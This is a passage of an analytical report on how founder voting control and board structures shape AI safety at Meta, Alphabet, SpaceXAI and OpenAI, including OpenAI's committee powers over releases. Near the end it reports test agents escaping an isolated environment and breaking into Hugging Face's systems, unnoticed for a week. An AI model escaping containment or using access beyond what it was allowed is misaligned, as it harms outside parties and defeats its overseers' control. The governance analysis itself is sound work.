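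These findings are good evidence that dual-class shares don't routinely keep bad managers in office, but much weaker evidence about founders who hold a majority of the votes. Field and Lowry (2022) found that in nearly 60% of dual-class listings the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes, often because a parent company held the high-vote shares. Aran and colleagues found no link between a chief executive's votes and the chance of departure, but with only 79 dual-class companies they could easily have missed one. A founder can also hand over management and keep the votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin did at Alphabet, and data on chief executives would record that as a normal succession.

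### Evidence closer to safety

Adams and Ferreira note that few papers on dual-class companies study anything beyond financial value, and their survey describes none that measures pollution, product recalls or legal violations.

Family businesses offer a more direct comparison. Research suggests that family-controlled companies pollute less than others, especially close to home, perhaps because the families want to protect their standing in the community. But families often have control without extra votes, and an AI model may harm people its maker will never meet.

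Voting control may also affect how much risk a company takes. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) studied 142 established American companies that adopted dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Over the next three years, insiders' share of the equity fell by five percentage points and their share of the votes rose by thirteen. At companies where insiders sold at least 2% of the equity, profitability and investment rose, and earnings went from unusually stable to about as volatile as the industry average. Controllers with less of their own money at stake seem to have accepted more risk, which at a frontier lab might include a hasty release.

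Leaders with voting control may also find it easier to be candid. Palas and Solomon (2022) found higher-quality financial reporting at dual-class companies, and Dayani (2026) found that these companies published more earnings forecasts, particularly when the news was bad. A leader nobody can dismiss has less to fear from admitting a problem, and might be more willing to publish alarming test results. These findings may not apply to AI safety, though, because investors soon learn whether an earnings forecast was right, while outsiders may never learn what a lab left out of a safety report.

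The evidence is thin overall. It gives some support to both the idea that voting control can make leaders more open and more careful about their reputation, and the idea that it makes them more willing to gamble when their stake is small.

### Sunset clauses

Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a sunset clause that would end a founder's extra votes after, for example, ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders independent of the founder voted to extend them. The founder would keep control while a young company was proving its strategy, and would later have to persuade those shareholders that the arrangement was still worthwhile. Cremers and colleagues favour a limit of at least seven years, in line with the age at which the premium they found turned into a discount.

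Founders rarely give up control without such a rule. Cremers and colleagues found that only about 18% of dual-class companies moved to equal votes within nine years of listing. Many companies have a sunset clause, but an earlier version of the study by Kim and colleagues found that most clauses took effect only when the founder transferred shares or their stake fell below a set level. A founder can put off either event. A fixed date, an age limit or a regular vote of the other shareholders is harder to avoid.

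Opponents of compulsory limits answer that nobody has to buy the shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares* (2019) defends share structures as private bargains that companies fit to their own circumstances. It cites the legal scholar Daniel Fischel's argument that selling shares with few or no votes in a new listing can never harm investors. If buyers expect the founder to abuse control, they will offer less, so the founder will bear the expected loss at the sale. This argument is strong for investors, but it doesn't show that the public is protected, because the public is not party to the sale.

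A limit may also discourage founders from listing. Adams and Ferreira warn that founders who cannot keep their votes may raise less money from the public, and a lab that stays private has to disclose less.

Kim and colleagues add an objection about incentives. Companies without a sunset clause initially lost value when they gave up dual-class shares, and their patent output fell persistently. Companies with a clause showed no discernible change in value. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders who knew their control would end had put less into the company from the beginning, so it had less to lose when that control ended. That is plausible, but investors may already have priced in the clause, and companies that accept a sunset clause probably differ from those that refuse one.

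The effect on safety depends mainly on who gets the power when the founder's control ends. If outside shareholders get it, the company becomes less cautious after a careful founder and more cautious after a careless one. In the earlier invented example, the clause makes companies safer on average only if fewer than two in seven founders are careful, because at two in seven the average founder is exactly as cautious as the shareholders.

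As a vote on extending the founder's control approaches, a founder who wants to keep that control also has a reason to please shareholders, perhaps by releasing a model sooner than the safety staff would like. A lab could remove this incentive by instead transferring the founder's votes to a mission guardian on a fixed date, although the guardian would need enough independence and technical knowledge to use the votes well.

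## What controlling founders have done about AI safety at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceXAI

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no sunset clause that would end founder control on a set date. If founder voting control alone made a lab careful or careless, we would expect the three companies to have treated safety in much the same way, and each to have been fairly consistent over time.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, can outvote all the other shareholders together. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, puts his share of the votes at 61%. In it, shareholders asked Meta to report voting results separately for each class of shares, because the combined totals hide what outside investors want.

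The vote totals can still be used to estimate how outside shareholders voted. Meta reported that holders of 1.76 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, took part in its annual meeting on May 27, 2026. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, which had 66% of the votes at the meeting. If he voted against a proposal that every Class A shareholder supported, it would lose by 66% to 34%. A proposal that received only 17% of the total vote could therefore have had the support of most Class A votes. Barchart reported that shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals at the meeting. In 2019, analysts who separated the two groups estimated that 68% of outside votes favoured an independent chair and 83% favoured equal votes for all shares, but both proposals failed.

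Zuckerberg therefore has as much freedom from investors as defenders of founder control could want. His record on content moderation suggests that this freedom doesn't make a policy last. After the 2016 American election, he built a large system for checking facts and removing harmful posts. On January 7, 2025, with the same control over the company, he announced that Meta would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States, loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and stop using automatic filters to look for minor violations. He said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

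Zuckerberg created an Oversight Board for Meta that was meant to be independent. The board, which began work in 2020, can overrule the company on individual posts but can only make recommendations about policy, so it could not stop him from changing the rules. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether the company had assessed their effect on human rights.

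Meta published its safety framework for advanced AI a month after the moderation announcement. It promised to withhold any model whose risks it judged "high", and to stop developing any whose risks it judged "critical", until safeguards reduced the risk. Senior managers would make those judgements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, credits Meta's latest framework with a more detailed account of risks and recommends that Meta set up a way to audit it. The experts thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company.

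Zuckerberg has also changed his mind about releasing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. People who download the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies. In July 2024 he argued that releasing weights was good for Meta and safer for the world than keeping them secret. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." In April 2026 Meta released the model Muse Spark but kept its weights private.

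A more cautious founder would do that, but so would one who had spent billions of dollars on researchers and computers and no longer wanted to give rivals the results for free. Whatever the motive, the change may make Meta's models look safer in tests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

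### Alphabet and DeepMind

Alphabet's controlling shareholders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, do not run its AI lab. Together they control 52% of the votes with less than 11% of the equity, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Neither has a majority alone, so the other shareholders could decide a vote only if the two disagreed. All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026 failed. One of them, to give each share an equal vote, won about 31% of the vote, so most outside investors who voted must have supported it.

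Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in December 2019 but are still directors. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists them and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, among ten nominees for the board. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is not on the list. Pichai or the board can replace him, and Page and Brin can replace the board.

Hassabis and his co-founders tried to avoid this position. When they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board. The Economist's *1843* magazine reported in 2019 that an agreement made at the sale gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. Google did not publish the names of the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. According to the Wall Street Journal, they wanted a legal structure like a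 nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Oversight of DeepMind's ethics went to a council made up mostly of Google executives.

DeepMind had little bargaining power because it was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and needed Google's money and computers. Its founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the company. The failure of the talks is good evidence that a lab leader's convictions cannot create an independent institution if the owner refuses. It is less clear what the failure shows about controlling founders. Page had championed the purchase of DeepMind, and the talks ended sixteen months after he handed over to Pichai. He and Brin could have insisted on a different outcome, but there is no public sign that they tried.

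Hassabis gained influence within Google in 2023, when the company merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put him in charge of both. He now leads the people who build Google's most capable models, and losing him would hurt the company. But the Future of Life Institute's experts could not tell which body inside the company, if any, can halt a release without the agreement of its top executives. In October 2025, Alphabet's directors created a Risk and Compliance Committee of only independent members to help oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The proxy statement's description of the committee's duties does not include the power to stop a model.

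In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, when thousands of employees protested against its work on a military drone project. Hassabis co-wrote the post presenting the new principles. The post cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In 2014 DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained a promise from Google not to use their technology for military purposes.

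Hassabis may have changed his mind about military work, or he may have accepted a decision he could not prevent. Outsiders cannot tell which from his public statements, so they are hard to use as evidence of what he would do with more power.

Sergey Brin, who has enough votes at Alphabet to help replace its board, has pressed for fewer restrictions. In a February 2025 memo to staff working on Google's Gemini models, which reached the press, he complained that the company's products were full of filters and said it could not "keep building nanny products." He had no executive post, but managers might well pay more attention to the memo because of his voting power.

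### SpaceXAI

Elon Musk warned about the dangers of AI for years before founding his own AI company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He set up xAI, now SpaceXAI, in Nevada the same month. According to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, in April 2023, with the aim of having a positive effect on society and the environment. It gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it. It still described itself in court as a benefit corporation from November 2024, when it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, until at least May 2025.

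The status had been weak protection, but the episode shows how easily a company can drop a stated purpose when no outside body guards it. By contrast, OpenAI's attempt to free its commercial company from its nonprofit's control was public and involved two attorneys general.

xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, another of his companies, bought xAI in February 2026. Both deals were between entities under common control, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After SpaceX listed its shares in June, Musk had 82.3% of the votes. Shortly before the listing, Fortune (2026) put his share of the equity at 42%. He also owns more than 90% of the Class B shares, and only Class B shareholders can remove him.

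Outside shareholders find it harder to bring a proposal to a vote at SpaceX than at Meta. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026), shareholders must have held at least 3% of the voting shares for six months to bring most kinds of proposal. A 3% stake was worth about $53 billion at the listing price. The shareholders must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Everyone except Musk holds less than 18% combined, so a shareholder who wanted a vote on the safety of Grok, the company's AI model, would have to ask Musk for his support.

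Grok's worst public failures came before the listing:

| Date | What happened | What the company changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions | xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. It published the instructions, promised a review of future changes and set up round-the-clock monitoring |
| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler in posts on X | xAI deleted posts, apologised and removed instructions that it said had caused the behaviour |
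| December 2025 and January 2026 | Users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children | X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing |

xAI responded each time, sometimes within a day. A founder with complete control can order a quick repair. But the new review of Grok's instructions in May did not prevent the failure in July, and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, without a safety report the day after the Hitler posts. That spring it had also missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. It published both the report and the framework in August.

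In January 2026 outside pressure seems to have mattered more than any internal check. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation, before X announced the broader restriction. SpaceX's prospectus confirms that the company has lost access to some markets because of regulatory action, and lists continuing investigations into sexualised images. It also shows that in June 2026 Grok still had a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and warns investors that such modes carry a greater risk of "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery."

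Anyone could see these harms. The evidence is also discouraging on whether SpaceXAI would withhold a model that could help somebody build a weapon. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's experts found no sign of a meaningful safety team at the company, and no procedure linking the danger thresholds in its safety framework to its release decisions. Musk warned about AI unusually early and strongly, so a founder's stated fears seem to be a poor guide to what their company will do.

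### Safety ratings and control

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by June 3. Scores run from 0 to 4. The July scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and the ranking from the previous edition, in December, comes from Fortune (2025).

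| Lab | Control at the time of the July index | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, July 2026 | Score and grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Mission guardian | 1 | 1 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Mission guardian | 2 | 2 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Two founders' votes | 3 | 3 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | One founder's votes | 6 | 4 | Between 0.65 and 2.01 |
| SpaceXAI | One founder's votes | 4 | 7 | 0.65 (F) |

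The two labs with mission guardians came first and second both times. If the order of the five labs were random, these two would still take the top two places one time in ten. The second edition adds little evidence, because it graded mostly the same companies on many of the same policies. The index itself also produces part of this pattern, because one of its six areas is governance and accountability, and the experts' reasons for ranking Anthropic first include its governance. A lab with a guardian may therefore score higher partly because it has one, even if the guardian has never stopped anything.

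SaferAI, a French nonprofit, produced a similar ranking in July 2025 when it scored companies on how well they managed risk. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The guardian-controlled labs again scored highest and Musk's was last of the five, but Meta was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. Both assessments depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so a lab that wrote excellent policies and ignored them could score well as long as nobody found out. As eWeek points out, the index scores also do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

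The institute's sympathies are a smaller problem than they might seem. Its experts mark companies down for neglecting existential risk, which critics of that idea would not do. But they also gave Musk's company a failing grade, even though he had given the institute $10 million in 2015.

The ratings are more useful for comparing the founder-controlled labs with one another. Google DeepMind scored three times as high as SpaceXAI, so founder control alone does not determine a lab's safety record. This roughly fits studies of powerful chief executives, which found that power makes results more variable, but three companies are far too few to confirm the pattern.

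The changes between the two editions are also hard to attribute to founder control. Meta rose two places and SpaceXAI fell three, from a D to an F, while Zuckerberg and Musk stayed firmly in charge. The founders' decisions may have changed, however. Between the two editions, SpaceX bought xAI and Meta moved away from open weights.

### Why five companies cannot settle the question

Measuring the effect of founder control would require separating it from the other differences between these labs, most obviously their business models. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling AI, Meta and Alphabet from advertising, and SpaceX from satellite internet. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, brought in 17% of the company's revenue in 2025 but took 61% of the three main segments' capital spending.

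Suppose a lab's safety score depends on both things:

score = *a* + *b* × *F* + *c* × *M*

*F* is 1 if founders' votes control the company and 0 otherwise. *M* is 1 if the company makes most of its money from something other than AI and 0 otherwise. In July 2026 *F* and *M* were both 1 at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, and both 0 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the sum of *b* and *c* can therefore be estimated from the scores. If the founder-controlled labs scored one point lower on average, founder control might account for the whole point, or the business model might. Founder control might also raise scores by one point while the business model lowers them by two.

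It is hard to separate a founder's influence from that of the company's structure. Bertrand and Schoar could estimate managers' influence because some managers moved between companies. But only Zuckerberg has run Meta, and only Musk has run xAI. Musk's character and his votes have both been present throughout his lab's history. Founders also chose their own structures, so Anthropic's trust may be a result of its founders' concern for safety as much as a cause of it.

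Meta's reversal on moderation and Google's on weapons came four weeks apart, either side of a new American president's inauguration. Companies without a controlling founder also changed their policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, and all four gave up earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. A change that happens under every structure at about the same time probably has a common cause, such as competition or politics. The labs' ages also differ, with DeepMind dating from 2010 and xAI from 2023, and a late entrant has less time to build a safety team and more catching up to do.

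The five labs are not fully separate cases. Google owns shares in Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until 2029, and after the first three months either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Musk's votes at SpaceX therefore give him some influence over Anthropic, a rival lab that has a body meant to protect its mission.

Anthropic has not fitted neatly into one group since its listing in November 2026, because its co-founders now hold the founder share alongside the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on that share that Musk and Zuckerberg do not face. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the number of founders in the company that holds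 it has been below three for 90 days. If Anthropic's ratings now fell while OpenAI's held steady, founder control could be the cause, but so could the pressure of having public shareholders for the first time.

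## Whether OpenAI's board can overrule its chief executive

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no founder's voting rights to protect him from dismissal. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which could dismiss him without investors' approval, did so, but he was back within four days. Since October 2025 OpenAI's directors have had more precise powers over safety than the directors who fired him, but they have not yet used them in a public dispute with him.

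### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned the company that managed its commercial business. The business's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition including lawyers and a former OpenAI employee that campaigned to keep the nonprofit in charge. The nonprofit's directors could therefore have delayed a product or replaced the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the board.

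Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board appointed interim chief executive after removing Altman.

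The board warned Microsoft only minutes before the announcement, and it gave employees no examples of the lack of candour it had cited. By Monday, November 20, Murati was backing Altman and the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

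The directors gave way the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, also joined the board. Altman returned as chief executive at once but did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

### Trust or safety

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. Stokel-Walker reports that the review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to it. OpenAI's summary of the review also ruled out worries about the pace of development or the company's finances. Shear had also written publicly, while interim chief executive, that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

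Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it. Toner gave this view some support in a 2024 interview. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. The Wall Street Journal later reported one example. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Toner asked for proof, she found it had approved only one.

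The review's account and Toner's conflict less than they seem to. A director who no longer believes the chief executive's reports about safety tests has lost trust in him and also has a safety problem, even if no particular product is in dispute. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the answer. The new directors commissioned the review and published only a summary, and Toner was defending a decision that had led to her losing her seat on the board.

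On either account, the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. The episode therefore tested whether the board could dismiss Altman, and it is only indirect evidence of whether the board could have made him withhold a product.

### Legal power and poor execution

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their discretion, and no court overturned the decision. They reinstated him because they expected the company to lose nearly all its staff. No change to the board's legal powers would have stopped employees from resigning or Microsoft from hiring them.

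The directors also handled the dismissal badly. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, warning to key people or a chance for Altman to answer. Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed, he thought because the board was inexperienced. A board with a documented case, a successor who wanted the job and an explanation for the staff might have held out longer.

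Even with a better explanation, the board might have lost, because employees would still have had financial reasons for wanting Altman back. A single episode is not enough to separate the effect of the directors' mistakes from that of the money at stake.

Dismissing a chief executive is also a drastic way to settle a disagreement about safety, because it makes every employee and investor choose between him and the board. Directors who could not enforce a dismissal might well be able to delay one model, because a delay affects employees and investors much less. The staff keep their jobs, their shares and their leader, and the investors lose some weeks or months of revenue.

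### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial business into a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have become a charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were already examining OpenAI's plans, and in May 2025 the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring on October 28.

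The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the commercial company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that a later round of fundraising may have diluted this to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the commercial company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

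The Foundation can also remove those directors, but it shares that power with shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes a rule that lets a two-thirds shareholder vote remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Investors who removed a director would not get to choose the replacement, but the threat of removal could still make a director hesitate to give up a lot of profit.

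Directors of a public benefit corporation owe the same balancing duty whoever appoints them. Before the settlement, the coalition warned that this could make the Foundation's power to appoint directors useless. If the Foundation dismissed directors for putting profit first, their successors might decide that the law required them to do the same. The attorneys general's most important condition solved this problem for safety and security by requiring directors to consider only the mission on those issues. The ordinary balance still applies to everything else, including lobbying.

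### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. In August, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, the head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, would join the committee. Altman left it in September, and Kolter became its chair. OpenAI says the committee reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model around then. By February 2025, the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied, according to OpenAI (2025).

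The attorneys general therefore made the committee's existing power harder to take away. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the Foundation, not the commercial company. It can require new safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The commercial company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

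That contract is not public, and its wording could matter a lot. If the committee has to approve each release, OpenAI must hold a model back until the members are satisfied. If the committee can only object, OpenAI can release a model unless the members act in time, which they can do only if somebody has told them about the danger. OpenAI also has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". These might include launch dates, military contracts, or the amount of computing power set aside for testing.

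### Who can enforce the conditions and who can change them

| Condition | Who can enforce it | How it could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors | The Foundation, as holder of the Class N shares; the attorneys general | The Foundation's directors could give up the right, with 21 days' notice to California |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general | By an amendment to the commercial company's charter |
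| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee, under its contract; the attorneys general | The Foundation's directors could alter its authority, with advance notice to California |
| The committee's chair and one other director sit only on the Foundation's board | The attorneys general | Only with the attorneys general's agreement |
| A majority of the commercial company's directors are independent | The attorneys general, although the commercial board judges who is independent | Only with the attorneys general's agreement |
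| The commercial company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | The attorneys general | Only with the attorneys general's agreement |

California and OpenAI can end their memorandum only if both consent in writing, and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes about it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set similar conditions. By law she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." The California memorandum gives neither these beneficiaries nor OpenAI's employees or customers the right to go to court themselves.

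The conditions have some weak points. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice to study certain changes at the Foundation's expense, and can then object or sue, but cannot veto them. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's directors decide whether to give up the Class N shares, so its strongest protection depends on people most of whom also sit on the commercial board. The list of changes that require notice doesn't include changes to the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, though California could still argue that repealing the rule would break the agreement.

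Critics of the settlement tend to undervalue one power of the attorneys general. The coalition itself points out that the attorneys general could take action if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because the committee's members owe their duties to a charity. But they would have to prove in court why part-time directors accepted a technical judgement, probably long after the release.

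### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's ordinary procedure gives the chief executive most of the authority before the committee becomes involved. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each major model for its ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that could make later models improve much faster. They look for risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

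The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a capabilities report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and propose better ones.

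The group's recommendation goes to the chief executive or his designate, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or his designate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. He can decide without the group, since OpenAI's rules expressly prevent it from blocking a decision by delay. The committee oversees this process from the Foundation and is the first body in the process whose members Altman does not appoint.

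Astra, the model that OpenAI placed in its Critical category for cybersecurity in 2026, exposed a gap in this procedure. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it would halt development of any such model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Astra reached it before the framework was updated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, after pausing some of its training, that it was rewriting the document. In the meantime, the advisory group had no written standard for Critical safeguards. The committee could act without one, but its members would have found it harder to tell Altman that his safeguards were inadequate.

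Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with a California law and a European code of practice. Under the California law, a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The coalition calls the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases outside the company. It also leaves out the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop development at the Critical level, so no statutory penalty backs that promise.

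### Who sits on the boards

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, were also directors of the commercial company. As Foundation directors, they are supposed to judge decisions they may have approved on the other board. The attorneys general require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their different duties, but training does not remove this difficulty.

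The coalition also counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are also customers. These ties are a reasonable concern, but they are a poor predictor of votes. D'Angelo was already running Quora in 2023, when he voted to fire Altman. A bank that uses OpenAI's models also has good reason to want them secure.

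The Foundation has its own financial interest in the commercial company's growth. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise from the valuation at the restructuring would make the company worth about $5 trillion. The money would go to charity, not to the directors, but the coalition worries that the prospect of it could bias the committee toward speed.

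Kolter was the only one of the ten to serve solely on the Foundation's board. He attends the commercial board's meetings as an observer and receives everything its directors regularly receive, along with any further information they get about safety. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to find a second director with no seat on the commercial board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. California's memorandum had called for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director in October 2025. But he meets Delaware's wording, and an outsider is probably more independent than an existing director who had just given up a seat on the commercial board.

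Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, until 2021. He later founded a nonprofit research centre and advised the American government on testing AI models. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of people permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that he owned no OpenAI shares.

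Some readers of Christiano's statement were unconvinced. One expected his association with OpenAI to discourage him from speaking frankly about AI companies. Another asked why he had never disclosed a non-disparagement agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, since the committee may have to rely, as a last resort, on a director's willingness to go public. Christiano answered at length, and the questioner found his explanation reasonable. He also acknowledged softening his public tone as a director, which is normal for a board member but makes it harder for outsiders to learn from him.

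Even with Christiano, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors sit solely on its board. They have more weight on the much smaller committee. But all the committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The members therefore rely largely on reports from people who work for Altman.

### What the committee has done

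The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, he said, the committee asked for more information before its final review, and the wait delayed a model. He reported no pushback.

This testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter did not name the models or the dangers, or say how long the delays lasted. OpenAI may have agreed without argument because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. There is no publicly known case in which Altman wanted to release a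 model, the committee refused, and he had to comply.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company attributed the delay to concerns its own researchers had raised, and its head of safety systems explained it. As far as the public record shows, the board did not overrule management. The delay is evidence that OpenAI's management will sometimes hold back a model, but it does not show what would happen if management disagreed with the committee.

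Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified at the trial, where he called the commercial company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark may mean little. But "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop the commercial company from releasing a model.

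A more basic criticism is that the committee's best-known power, to halt releases, does not address dangers that arise before a model is released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 700 agents took part, and OpenAI did not realise for a week that they were responsible. It had not released the model, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. One reader of Christiano's statement argued more generally that most of the danger comes from training models and running them inside the company.

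The committee's authority is broader than this criticism implies, since it covers safety practices in "model development and deployment" and lets the committee demand safeguards short of a halt. The committee could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests if it had known enough. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them was not necessary. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and testing resumed three days later, after a repair. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anybody told the committee about these events at the time, but it has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

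The committee may need prompt reports of near misses more than further legal powers. The attorneys general gave Kolter a right to any safety information the commercial board receives, but that right is of little use if the staff who notice a problem think it too minor to report.

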